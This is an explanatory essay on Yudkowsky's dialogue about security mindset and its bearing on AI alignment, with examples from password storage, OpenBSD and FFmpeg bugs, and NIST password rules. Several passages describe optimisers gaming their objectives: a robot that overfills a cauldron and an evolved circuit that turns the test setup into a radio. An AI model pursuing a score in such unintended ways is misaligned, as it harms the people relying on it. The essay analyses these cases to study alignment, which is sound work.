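# Yudkowsky's "Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia" and AI alignment

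## The dialogue and the idea it took from computer security

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* is a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky about how to build secure software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it on 25 November 2017. Yudkowsky's underlying concern was alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. He held that alignment requires a habit of thought that good security engineers have and most other engineers lack, and he used password files, bounced e-mails and operating systems to explain it.

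Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and was a Senior Research Fellow there when the dialogue appeared. MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013 and spent the next five years mainly on mathematical problems relevant to alignment. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the institute's researchers now expect that developing smarter-than-human AI this decade would bring an "unprecedented catastrophe".

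The dialogue builds on *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford University on 5 May 2016. He introduced alignment there through the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. In his example, an engineer gives a robot a score of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The engineer also cares about the workshop floor and people's lives, but the score leaves these out. A sufficiently capable robot therefore keeps pouring, because each extra bucket slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full. Yudkowsky says alignment theory begins when someone asks how to fix the score so that it does not break again later. In MIRI's abridged transcript, *AI Alignment*, he compared the difficulty of doing this to that of rocketry, space probes that nobody can reach for repairs, and cryptography. The dialogue develops the comparison with cryptography and computer security.

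The dialogue takes place in a conference hotel between Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable Internet, and Coral, a computer security professional. Amber begins by asking, reasonably, why security should be a separate subject. Programmers already try to make computers do what they want, and nobody wants an operating system that lets in strangers, just as nobody wants one that crashes. Amber then repeatedly paraphrases Coral's view, and Coral develops the argument by telling her she is almost right and correcting her. Yudkowsky wrote both parts, so Coral's victories over Amber aren't in themselves evidence for her view. He leaves the fiction twice to speak about AI, first in the middle, "stepping out of character for a moment", and again near the end, where he gives his own work on alignment as the reason for an exercise that Coral has just set.

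### Schneier's essay

The term "security mindset" comes from Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security. His *Wired* essay *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (Schneier, 2008) begins with an ant farm that he and a friend had once unpacked. Instead of ants, the box held a card for the buyer to fill in with an address so that the company could mail some. The friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, while Schneier noticed that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. His other example was SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, which people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier pointed out that he could paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police.

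In both cases the designer imagined a customer using the product as intended, while Schneier asks what someone with other purposes could do with it. Good engineering, he wrote, involves thinking about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how to make them fail. He said this doesn't come naturally to most people, including engineers. He also thought it was far harder to teach than domain expertise such as cryptography or safecracking, but he praised a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach it. One of Kohno's students had picked up her car from a dealership's service department by giving only her last name, and she described how a thief might do the same.

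Schneier also posted the essay on his blog, as *The Security Mindset*, and several engineers reasonably objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, drew a distinction that preserves most of Schneier's point. Engineers mostly examine unintelligent failures, such as too much lateral force on a building, a flood that alters the soil under it, or a lightning strike, while security professionals examine failures that an intelligent being causes on purpose. Cahalan added that unintelligent failures are often orders of magnitude more likely, so in practice the engineer may be the better person to listen to.

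Yudkowsky divides Schneier's "security mindset" into two skills. Coral calls imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia", and treats questioning one's own assumptions as a further and rarer skill. Coral says outright that the division is Yudkowsky's own, as is the term "happy innocent" for a person who imagines only how a system will work. Amber suggests the name "deep security" for the rarer skill, and Coral accepts it without much enthusiasm. Amber also suspects that Yudkowsky has stolen Schneier's term for a new idea. Coral answers that security professionals already use the term for both skills, and that only the separate name for the easier one is unconventional. Schneier's essay gives this answer limited support, because he describes the mindset there as thinking like an attacker, and Coral classes his examples of the ants and SmartWater as ordinary paranoia. The evidence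 that professionals also mean something deeper comes from a passage Coral quotes from another blog, Freedom to Tinker.

Much of the material in the dialogue had appeared earlier. SmartWater, the Freedom to Tinker passage and the advice on storing passwords are all in *AI safety mindset*, a reference page last updated in August 2017. That page is mainly about AI, draws its analogies from security, and treats the security mindset as a single thing. The November dialogue was new in dividing the mindset into two parts and in having Coral talk mostly about ordinary software.

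### The one-kilobyte argument

Coral meets Amber's opening doubt with some arithmetic. Imagine a program that takes in one kilobyte of input per session. That is 8,000 bits, each of them 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, which Coral rounds to 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that the program does what its designer intended on nearly all of these and misbehaves on a googol of them, 10¹⁰⁰. A googol is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. As a share of the possible inputs, however, it comes to

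10¹⁰⁰ ÷ 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰.

Now let the program receive a billion random inputs every second. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so a program running since the beginning would have received some 4.4 × 10²⁶ inputs. The expected number of misbehaving ones among them is

4.4 × 10²⁶ × 10⁻²³⁰⁰ = 4.4 × 10⁻²²⁷⁴.

Running the program a trillion times longer would only change the exponent from −2274 to −2262. The same calculation shows how little random testing can establish. Even if random tests found no misbehavior over the whole age of the universe, there could still be something like 10²³⁷³ misbehaving inputs.

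Someone who understands the program doesn't need to sample inputs. A googol is roughly 2³³², so the misbehaving inputs might be, for instance, all those in which 7,668 particular bits have fixed values and the other 332 can vary. A person who has read the code and seen which values cause the trouble can write them down and succeed on the first try.

Coral's argument makes two assumptions. The first is that the inputs are uncorrelated with misbehaviour, though they need not be random. Real users send names and photographs, and the conclusion holds for them as long as nothing draws them towards the faulty inputs. The second is the figure of a googol, which is stipulated. Real programs often misbehave on a much larger share of their inputs, which is why random testing finds bugs at all. Coral's argument applies to the bugs that remain after such testing.

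In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported such leftover flaws, which a language model from the AI company Anthropic had found in widely used software. One was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. Researchers have tested FFmpeg heavily by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. When FFmpeg decodes a video in the common H.264 format, it handles each frame in pieces called slices and keeps a table of which slice owns which block of pixels. In that table, the number 65,535 means that no slice owns the block. The slices are also numbered, with no upper limit. Real video uses only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice number gets that high. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, the last slice is number 65,535, because the count starts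 at zero. The decoder then treats the empty space beside the picture as part of that slice, writes outside its proper memory and crashes.

Fuzzers and human reviewers missed this flaw for 16 years. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model found it by reading the source code, guessing where a weakness might lie, and running the program to check. The flaw was a modest security hole, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. It still fits Coral's argument closely, because the faulty line was visible in the code but did harm only in a state that random videos practically never reach.

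### Selection without an enemy

Amber concludes that security is harder because the programmer faces an adversary who may be more intelligent. This is one of the paraphrases that Coral calls almost right. Coral says the adversary matters less than "the optimization part". Something is choosing inputs in a way that correlates with misbehaviour, so it reaches states that chance would never reach. The opponent's intelligence would make no difference if the program had no misbehaving states, but if it has some, anything that steers towards them is dangerous, even if it isn't clever.

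An attacker often needs only a small amount of feedback. *AI safety mindset* gives the example of a program that checks a 20-character password one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess when the first byte is correct. Without timing information, an attacker faces 256²⁰ possible strings of bytes, about 10⁴⁸. An attacker who measures the delay can find the first byte, then the second, and so on. This takes at most 20 × 256 = 5,120 different guesses, each repeated many times to average out network noise.

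*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) describes a case with no hostile attacker. A fuzzer called afl was given a text file containing only the word "hello" and run on a program that expects JPEG images. The program rejected the file immediately. But afl keeps any altered file that sends the program down a path it has not taken before, and makes its next alterations to that file. It eventually produced valid JPEGs, which blind alteration would practically never have done.

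Nate Soares of MIRI described a stranger case in a talk that the Future of Life Institute published in April 2017. Two researchers, Bird and Layzell, wanted a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. They evolved one with a genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the ones that score best. The evolved circuit did not use the chip's capacitor. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and played the test device's own signal back to it. Soares pointed out that even this very simple program, searching a small space of designs, found one that its programmers had not imagined.

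The term "adverse optimization" comes from the dialogue's sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, which appeared the same month. It means any process, with or without a hostile mind, that selects for the rare states in which a system misbehaves. Coral says in the sequel that the pressure can be external or internal, so it may come from an attacker or from a search that part of the system carries out itself. This differs from Cahalan's distinction, which depends on intent. Nobody intended Bird and Layzell's circuit to turn into a radio, so Cahalan's test makes it a natural failure, but an engineer who estimated its likelihood the way one estimates the likelihood of floods and lightning would have been badly wrong.

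An attacker selects for misbehaviour directly. The genetic algorithm selected for a high score, and it ended in a strange state only because that state scored well. A process that is not hostile is "adverse" only where what it selects for goes together with misbehaviour. Soares gave a reason to expect this of AI systems that search through many options: an objective is often best satisfied at some extreme, and the cases nobody foresaw tend to lie at extremes. Neither he nor Yudkowsky supposed that an AI system must be an attacker. Yudkowsky said in his Stanford talk that the code is no intelligent adversary "if everything goes right". The comparison with computer security depends only on the weaker claim about search, but arithmetic about kilobytes cannot establish that claim.

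## Ordinary paranoia and deep security mindset

In MIRI's dialogue, Coral defines ordinary paranoia as the skill of imagining attacks, including weird and clever ones, and blocking them. She defines deep security mindset less precisely, as "defending against mistakes in your own assumptions rather than against external adversaries". She admits this is a platitude and illustrates it with examples, mainly a file of passwords. In her examples, a person with deep security mindset asks which assumptions a system's safety rests on, and redesigns the system to depend on fewer, more reliable ones. Coral thinks a security professional needs both skills.

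### The password file

The simplest way for a computer to check passwords is to store them in a file and look up a user's password at each login. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the file, so they move the file to an area of the disk that is harder to read. Coral is uneasy because the system is still safe only if nobody can read the file. The special code that guards it runs less often than other code, so its bugs are more likely to go unnoticed. There may also be a way to get data off the disk without going through that code.

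Amber suggests encrypting the file, which means scrambling it so that only someone with the key can restore it. But the computer has to decrypt the passwords to check them, so it must keep the key somewhere, and a thief may be able to steal that too. Even without the key, an attacker might trick the system into decrypting a password at the wrong moment, since it decrypts passwords as part of its normal work.

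Coral's solution is to store no passwords. A one-way hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The string is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it except by guessing texts and hashing each one. When a user chooses a password w, the computer stores the hash H(w) and discards w. When somebody later types x, the computer computes H(x) and lets them in if it equals H(w). A thief who copies the file gets H(w), but typing that into the login box fails because the computer hashes the input and compares H(H(w)) with H(w).

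Encrypting the password file still assumes that something on the disk stays secret, but now it is the key instead of the file. Hashing the passwords removes that assumption, because the machine no longer stores anything it could turn back into a password. But it does assume that nobody can reverse the hash or guess the password.

Salting makes it slower to guess passwords across many accounts. A salt is a random string, different for each user, that the computer includes when it calculates the hash and stores beside the result. Without salts, a thief can hash "password" once and look for the result among a million accounts, rather than having to calculate a new hash for each one. But a salt isn't secret, and it does little to protect a single user whose password is easy to guess.

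A former security consultant, commenting on MIRI's dialogue, gave rough numbers for the remaining risk. As long as the password file is safe, attackers have to guess through the login page, which can limit how often they try. A password with 30 bits of randomness, or about a billion possibilities, is then often good enough, because trying them all at one guess a second would take 34 years. A thief who has the file can test guesses on private hardware, and at a billion guesses a second the same search takes one second. Sites can slow this down with a deliberately slow hash. Even so, the consultant considered any password below 45 bits lost after a theft, and thought users with passwords below 80 bits should feel uncomfortable. Coral's initial claim that a thief who reads the file still can't supply a password the system accepts is therefore true only of strong passwords. She soon adds that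 she would salt the hashes and also keep the file hard to read.

The consultant found that hashing still leaves the assumption that attackers can't read the server's memory. On an ordinary website, the browser sends the password itself, and the server holds it in memory briefly before hashing it. As a first repair, the server could send the browser the salt and a single-use random number. The browser would hash the password, combine the result with that number, hash again, and send only the final string. The server would then never see the password, and an eavesdropper couldn't reuse the string. But anyone who had copied the server's file could now log in without a password, since the last step needs only the stored hash. The repair would therefore depend on keeping the file secret, an assumption that hashing had removed. The consultant pointed out the same weakness in a later version of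 the scheme, and fixed it by having the browser derive two linked keys from the password. The server stores only the public key, which is enough to check a user's identity but not to impersonate the user. A professional needed several attempts to reach this design, so keeping track of a design's assumptions is clearly hard even for people who know to look for them.

### Seven keys

Amber isn't convinced that her own idea differs in kind from Coral's. She asks whether requiring a thief to steal both the encrypted file and a key isn't safer than requiring only one theft. Coral asks why she doesn't also encrypt the key, hide the new key somewhere else, and repeat this until there are seven keys. Amber feels that this would be silly but can't say why. Coral answers that the thefts aren't independent. A thief who has stolen the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly,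 and can then read the other keys too.

A small model makes this precise. Let c be the chance that the thief finds one flaw that bypasses every hiding place. If there is no such flaw, let p be the chance of finding any particular key, independently of the others. With n keys, the chance that the thief gets them all is

P(all stolen) = c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so no number of keys can bring the risk below c. Here are the results for p = 10%, with figures for c chosen purely as an illustration:

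| Keys | c = 0 | c = 5% | c = 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 16.75% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% | 8.43% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.10% | 7.59% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 5.00% | 7.50% |

If c were zero, seven keys would be 100,000 times safer than two. With c at 5%, going from two keys to seven reduces the risk only from 5.95% to about 5.00%. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one event defeats all the safeguards together.

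Each hiding place also needs its own code, and Coral points out that the code for the fourth key may contain a bug that lets a thief read the disk. Seven keys are worse than two if the extra code raises c from 5% to more than 5.95%. Amber has a point about the second key, which cuts the risk by more than half in this model, but she would be wrong to expect the same gain from the next five.

### The safety story and extra layers

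Amber now proposes that the deeper skill is making systems simpler. Coral calls this almost right, but says that hashing simplifies the reasoning about the system. In her view, a system's security rests on a safety story, a chain of reasoning and factual assumptions about why the system is safe. She wants as few assumptions in it as possible, though she prefers two true assumptions to one false one.

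Extra layers can make a safety story stronger when any one of them would be enough. If two independent assumptions are each 90% likely to be true, a system that needs both has an 81% chance of being safe, and a system that needs only one of them has a 99% chance. Coral accepts this, but she wants the main defence to be one that should work on its own, with the others as fallbacks. She also requires that an added layer not make the whole system harder to understand or give attackers more to attack. Her treatment of passwords meets this condition. The hash protects against someone reading the disk, restricted access to the file protects against a secret weakness in the hash, and the salt helps if a weak password has slipped through and a thief has the file.

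She contrasts this with an amateur who invents twenty codes and applies them one after another, hoping that at least one will hold. She expects an intern at the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, to crack them all in an afternoon. The codes probably share weaknesses that the amateur can't see. They may not even provide twenty layers of protection, since applying twenty codes that each swap the letters of the alphabet for other letters is equivalent to applying one such code.

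Another commenter on MIRI's dialogue gave an example in which splitting a secret into many parts is itself a deep defence. In Adi Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, several trustees each hold a share of a secret key, and they can recover it only if enough of them combine their shares. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each trustee gets a different point on the line. Any two trustees can draw the line and find the key. One trustee alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. A version that requires four trustees uses a curve that takes four points to determine.

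Suppose seven trustees hold shares, any four shares are enough, and a thief has an independent 10% chance of getting each one. The thief has a 0.27% chance of getting four or more, and the owners can lose three shares without losing the key. This is far better than keeping seven keys on one disk, because a thief can't get the shares of trustees in different places by reading a single disk. The commenter added that the parts must be deliberately different, with different people and operating systems, and thought that secret sharing inside one ordinary operating system would achieve little.

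Secret sharing is consistent with what Coral says about layers, but it rules out the cruder reading that fewer parts are always better. It still needs a safety story, and that story assumes the trustees are independent. In the basic scheme, for instance, the trustees combine their shares on one machine to use the key. That machine then holds the whole secret, so a thief who controls it doesn't need to steal any shares.

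### Harmless failures

Coral borrows her next example from the computer scientist Ed Felten, who responded to Schneier's essay in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Companies that didn't want replies to their emails often gave donotreply@donotreply.com as the sender's address. They didn't own that domain, and eventually somebody registered it and began to receive everything sent there. Some automatic notices about undeliverable messages included the original text, which exposed bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

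Felten uses "harmless failure" for anomalous behaviour that does no direct damage, and he thinks the companies must have seen the stray replies this way. They could have studied what those replies might contain and, if they were clever enough, realized that some of it was dangerous. Or they could have decided, without any such study, that no good could come of sending mail to a domain they didn't control, and stopped doing it. Felten warns that attackers can often combine several harmless failures into a dangerous one.

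One reader of the post doubted that the companies had thought about it at all, and suspected they had just expected people not to reply. In the dialogue's terms, that would make them happy innocents. A commenter on the dialogue thought ordinary paranoia should have been enough to foresee someone registering the domain. Both views are plausible, so the leak doesn't show that the companies needed a deep security mindset.

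The two skills still lead to different repairs. A company that foresees this attack can register the domain itself, but Coral would still want to know why its bounced messages contain bank statements. She asks whether the notices could leave out the original text, whether the sender could check that an address exists before writing to it, and whether such material belongs in unencrypted e-mail at all. If the belief that these replies go nowhere is false, somebody registering the domain is only one of the things that can go wrong, and she doesn't want to have to study the others.

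### OpenBSD

Coral's other illustration is OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. She says they consider any bug that could crash the system a critical security hole. In her account, an ordinary paranoid doesn't think a crash is critical until somebody shows that it lets anyone steal data. Someone with deep security mindset reasons that nothing in that part of the system should be able to crash it, so a crash means that some code doesn't work as its programmers believed, and nobody knows what else it might do.

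OpenBSD's practice is less strict than Coral's version of it. The project labels each patch either "security fix" or "reliability fix", and in 2026 it put a crash that a malicious server could cause under reliability. In October it did the same with a bug that could make a program write outside its proper memory, according to OpenBSD's list for release 8.0. In the talk *From Report to Patch, the OpenBSD Errata Process*, Bluhm (2026) lists remote crashes of the kernel, the core of the system, as one of nine categories for sorting reports, and includes exploitability in the rating of a bug. In the abstract, Bluhm, an OpenBSD developer since 2007, asks where the line runs between security issues and regular bug fixes, a distinction that Coral's version leaves no room for. But Bluhm also notes that fixing a bug is easier than analysing it, which is a good practical reason to follow Coral's advice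 and repair a fault before anyone knows whether an attacker could use it.

In 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the FFmpeg flaw, had also found a way to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP. TCP, the protocol that carries most Internet traffic, numbers the bytes it sends, and a receiver can acknowledge separate ranges of them. OpenBSD keeps a list of "holes", the ranges still missing. When an acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD deletes the holes that the acknowledgement fills and, if there is a new gap, adds a hole to the end of the list.

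The code checked where an acknowledged range ended but not where it started. This was usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. A second fault caused a crash if one acknowledgement both deleted the only hole and called for a new one, because the system tried to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed. For this to happen, the range had to start both below the hole and above every byte acknowledged so far, which looked impossible. But the system compared positions by subtracting 32-bit numbers, which wrap around when they get too large, so both comparisons came out true if the range started about 2³¹ away from the real data.

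A programmer had written the false belief into a code comment at the point of the crash, stating that the last hole "is p (and it's not NULL)", where NULL means a pointer to nothing. OpenBSD (2026) fixed the problem on 25 March by rejecting ranges that start too early and checking that p isn't NULL. Carlini and colleagues put the bug's age at 27 years, and Bluhm at 24. Either way, it survived for decades in a project famous for careful code review, until a search of a thousand runs costing less than $20,000 found it.

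Plura writes in *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site heise, that the bug probably never caused a crash in practice. OpenBSD labelled this patch a reliability fix too, and kept advertising "only two remote holes in the default install" in some 30 years. By Coral's standard, a crash that anyone on the Internet could cause would surely have counted as a third hole.

A more serious case followed in October. In *Big Fish*, Griffiths (2026) described a counter in the OpenBSD kernel that turned negative when it went above 32,767. The flaw was about 37 years old and came from the code from which OpenBSD descends. Combined with a separate memory error, it let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. Felten's warning about failures that pile up applies to both cases.

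Coral says that people with the mindset sometimes fail to build secure systems, and that people without it always fail if the system is at all complex. The OpenBSD bugs are good examples of the first claim but don't bear on the second. Testing the second would require evidence about systems built by people who lack the mindset, and a way to identify those people without looking at whether their systems were secure. Coral doesn't give one. If every failure shows that the designers lacked the mindset, the claim is true by definition.

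Her more modest claim is that the mindset gives a chance of holding out longer, and the Anthropic report supports this a little. The remote crash was the most serious flaw the model found in OpenBSD. In FreeBSD, a related system, it exploited a flaw in the file-sharing server to take complete control of the machine over the network, without a password. That is only one comparison, and Carlini and colleagues don't say whether they searched both systems equally hard.

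### The demand for a proof of concept

An obvious drawback of Coral's attitude is that people can worry about any number of assumptions. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, a post about what AI alignment researchers could learn from computer security, makes this objection from inside the security field. "POC" stands for "proof of concept", a working demonstration of an attack, and "GTFO" is a rude way of telling people without one to leave. "Wordcelism" is slang for relying too much on verbal argument.

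According to the post, people remember the warnings that came true and forget the others, and security researchers earn more when threats look serious. Beginners also underestimate defenders. They keep finding attacks that almost work but fail on small technical details, because engineers anticipated them. The post calls this "seeing ghosts", a chess term for when a weak player defends against imagined threats and misses the real ones. So the field gives credit only to someone who has made an attack work, at least against a toy program.

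The post illustrates this with an imaginary conversation about fingerd, a real network program of the 1980s. A partygoer who has only heard about memory errors warns its developer that an attacker might overwrite the program's code with an overlong message. They agree to make the code read-only. But the attack they imagined doesn't normally work, and the real one takes a different route and brings down most of the Internet. In a second version, the developer demands a demonstration, and the partygoer spends eight weeks producing one. An overlong message overwrites the address to which the program returns after finishing a task, sending it to instructions hidden in the message. They respond by preventing the program from running instructions in that part of memory. This defence addresses the real attack, but the attacker gets around it by stringing together pieces of the program's own code,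 and the Internet still goes down.

So even in the post's own story, the demonstration leads to a better shallow defence but not a deep one. According to the post, the first pair fail mainly because neither has security mindset. They should have treated such bugs as errors in their understanding of the code, and changed the language or the compiler so that memory errors couldn't happen. This is almost exactly Coral's view. The post's objection is to people who speculate about attacks without knowing the system, and Coral doesn't defend them.

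The dialogue also answers the demand itself. Coral thinks a false belief about a system matters before anyone has an exploit, and a crash is enough to prove the belief false. The crash is itself a proof of concept, though of a mistake and not yet of a theft. Bluhm's talk shows how useful this kind of proof can be. OpenBSD received two reports about its list of holes in TCP connections. Carlini's described a real remote crash. The other claimed that an attacker could corrupt the list, and Bluhm dismissed it as complete nonsense. Developers who took every alarming report at face value would have wasted time on it.

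The two positions still conflict over assumptions that nobody has yet shown to be false. Until 2026 no one had shown that the comment that p is "not NULL" was false, though it had been wrong for more than two decades. A programmer who didn't want to depend on it could have added the missing check in a few characters, without imagining any attack. But a large program depends on thousands of such assumptions, and Bluhm lists the risk of breaking something as a consideration in fixing bugs. Coral's advice is better than waiting for proof when removing an assumption is as easy as hashing a password or checking a pointer. If removing it means rewriting a system in another language, it is sensible to ask for a working attack first, provided that someone can build one safely. One reader of the post remarked that nobody should want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and proposed a milder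 rule for such cases, which was to produce a demonstration or admit to being unsure.

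## Is the deeper skill rare, and can it be taught?

Coral sorts people who build software into three levels. Happy innocents don't ask how their system could fail, ordinary paranoids do, and people with deep security mindset also question their own assumptions. Coral believes that each step up takes a different kind of thinking and that many people will never manage the second step.

### The innocent's cipher

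Coral's example of innocence is a homemade cipher that she calls Fast XOR. XOR is an operation on two bits that gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. The inventor picks a password, repeats it until it is as long as the message, and XORs the two together. A computer stores the letter H as 01001000 and k as 01101011. If the message starts with H and the password with k, the encrypted message starts with

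01001000 ⊕ 01101011 = 00100011.

The recipient XORs this with k to get back H, but XORing it with H gives k, so anyone who can guess a stretch of the message as long as the password can work out the password and read the rest. Guessing is often easy because many kinds of file begin with standard bytes. Wherever the original file has a long run of zeros, the encrypted file contains the password itself.

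Coral says that if someone asks the inventor what could go wrong, he may answer that a user who loses the password will never recover the data, because the cipher is too strong. Even his imagined disaster assumes the cipher works. Coral says this is one reason professionals tell people not to invent their own cryptography. An ordinary paranoid would look for weaknesses and ask skilled people to find more, but some innocents can't take the attacker's side even when asked.

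### What Coral claims about talent

Coral compares security to programming, which some people pick up at five from a page of simple programs and others struggle with at 25. The five-year-old still improves greatly with practice, and advice can help the adult a little. She says talent for security also "vastly benefits from training and practice". She doesn't know whether people who fail to take an attacker's view lack the ability or have some instinct that suppresses it.

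Coral is more pessimistic about the deeper skill. She expects that many people will be unable to think this way, and tells Amber that she may be one of them. When Amber suggests the difference is only one of degree, Coral concedes that real categories are often fuzzy, but says the distinction remains whether one calls it qualitative or quantitative. She still thinks fewer people can invent deep defences than can imagine attacks. She also warns underconfident readers against assuming they lack the talent.

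MIRI's sequel of 26 November 2017 adds that both skills are separate from general intelligence and programming ability, and that leaders who lack the deeper one can't recognise it in advisers. Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr. Topaz, isn't worried about people tricking the drones out of money, because he assumes nobody will program them to give it away. Amber points to his advances in drone technology, but Coral doesn't think they make him more likely to build a secure system. She borrows the investor Paul Graham's argument that most chief executives have too little taste in design to tell which designers have it. In the same way, she expects investors to hire someone who just talks a lot about safety. She thinks a project this new needs a cofounder with the mindset, since an outside adviser would have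 to win an argument over every precaution.

### Websites that demand a punctuation mark

Coral's main evidence for this is the state of the Internet, and her main example is websites that require passwords to mix capitals, small letters, numbers and punctuation. Such a site accepts "Password1!" and rejects "correct horse battery staple", a phrase from the web comic XKCD. Coral infers that nobody near the chief executive had both the knowledge and the status to object. She would measure the password's entropy instead. She guesses that whoever popularised the mixed-character rule was reasoning differently from whoever thought of measuring entropy.

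Entropy is a measure of unpredictability. If a computer picks a password at random from N equally likely ones, the password has log₂ N bits of entropy. Eight random characters from the 94 on a standard keyboard give 94⁸ possibilities, or about 52 bits. Four random words from a list of 2,048 give 2,048⁴ = 2⁴⁴ possibilities, or 44 bits. If some passwords are likelier than others, and p(x) is the probability of the password x, the entropy is

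H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The formula describes a way of choosing passwords, so nobody can calculate the entropy from a single password. A commenter on the sequel pointed out that a perfectly random generator will occasionally produce "aaaaaaaaaa". A server can't determine from the string alone whether it came from the generator or from a lazy user.

The mixed-character rule owes much of its popularity to the *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, first published in June 2004, which Bill Burr and two colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its appendix on passwords is mostly about estimating entropy. The estimate starts with 4 bits for the first character and adds 2 bits for each of the next seven, 1.5 for each of the next twelve, and 1 for each character after that. A password gets 6 more bits if the site requires both capitals and characters that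 aren't letters, and up to 6 more if the site rejects common passwords. An eight-character password has an estimated 18 bits without either rule and 30 bits with both.

Burr and his colleagues also expected users to satisfy such rules "in the simplest and most predictable manner", often with a capital at the start and punctuation at the end. As an alternative to fixed rules, they suggested that a site could estimate each password's entropy and accept any above a minimum, for example 24 bits. Coral proposed nearly the same thing 13 years later. Her guess about two kinds of thinking fails here, since the same people promoted both the rule and the measurement.

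Their formula would have given Coral's favourite password, "correct horse battery staple", a high score of 44 bits for its 28 characters (including spaces), even though it has no capitals or digits. But "rA1nbow!", her example of a weak password that satisfies the rules, would have scored 18 + 6 = 24 bits and barely passed, unless the site also checked for disguised dictionary words.

When NIST published these numbers, it wrote that it had little data on the passwords people choose, and that treating passwords like ordinary English was "a big assumption". According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr had looked for data and found none, and was under pressure to finish. A researcher's summary on Security Boulevard (2010) reported that NIST's entropy model did not match how people really use passwords. Bonneau's *The science of guessing* analysed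 the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users and concluded that no sample of realistic size is large enough to estimate their entropy. Coral's alternative is therefore much harder to carry out than she implies.

"Much of what I did I now regret," Burr said in 2017, according to *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017). The article also says that Burr's guideline advised changing passwords every 90 days. But NIST's *Electronic Authentication* (2004), a bulletin that summarised the guideline when it was new, states that the guideline set no minimum length and didn't require frequent changes. The bulletin warned that people who had to change very complex passwords often would keep lists under their keyboards. Websites seem to have copied the visible rule without the reasoning. This supports Coral's remark in the sequel that they were imitating impressive-looking mistakes,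 but it doesn't show that they lacked a rare talent.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbids mixed-character rules and scheduled password changes. A password that is the only protection for an account must have at least 15 characters. The site must check it against a list of common and stolen passwords and limit failed login attempts. NIST also recommends letting users see what they type. Coral asked for this in 2017, because someone who can't see a long password may type it into the browser's address bar and copy it from there, and the browser may send it to a search service.

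NIST's appendix *Strength of Passwords* gives the reasons. Someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1!" when a site requires more kinds of character, so attackers try that too. But NIST also considers the entropy of passwords that people choose hard to estimate, and relies mainly on length. So Coral was right about the rule, but the new standard isn't the one she proposed. The new standard also includes a list of forbidden passwords, a measure she mocks in the sequel when an imaginary executive boasts of rejecting over nine thousand of them.

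### Talent or incentives

A commenter on the dialogue who had recently taken a computer security class thought bad password rules had a simpler explanation, which is that checking for a digit is much easier than measuring entropy. In the commenter's view, the rule is for people who would otherwise use "password" at their bank, and the programmer's job is to finish the feature, not to find the best design.

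The commenter explained most other insecure software in the same way, and described two former employers. One had suffered a large data breach and paid expensive consultants to review its code, but it hired no security team and never took a basic step that would have stopped the same flaw from coming back. The other had a security team, but attackers still got malicious code onto its site because an engineer had used the ordinary print function instead of the safe one the company required. Searching the code for the ordinary function would have found the mistake. Fixing these problems required someone's time rather than a rare thinker, but people don't get promoted for preventing attacks that nobody notices.

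Coral infers from the Internet's insecurity that talent is scarce, but this inference is weak if companies have little reason to use the talent they have. She partly accepts this in the sequel, where she says that fixing bugs as they show up isn't the wrong decision for software that handles nothing valuable and can't hurt anyone. She would reply that many insecure companies do have a lot to lose. That is true, but the engineer who writes the login page may still have more reason to meet a deadline than to make the page secure. The commenter also offered PayPal as a counterexample to her despair over Mr. Topaz. PayPal's founders did not expect fraud to be a problem, but the company later succeeded largely because it was good at fighting fraud.

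The same commenter doubted that the deeper skill is separate from ordinary paranoia and thought the two lie on a continuum. The commenter reasoned that exam scores in the class would have had two peaks if people either have the skill or lack it, but they had only one. This is weak evidence, because two equally large groups with bell-shaped scores of the same spread produce a single peak unless their averages differ by more than two standard deviations. If only one student in fifty had the skill, a second peak would be almost impossible to see. The exam also covered many specific flaws that a student could memorise.

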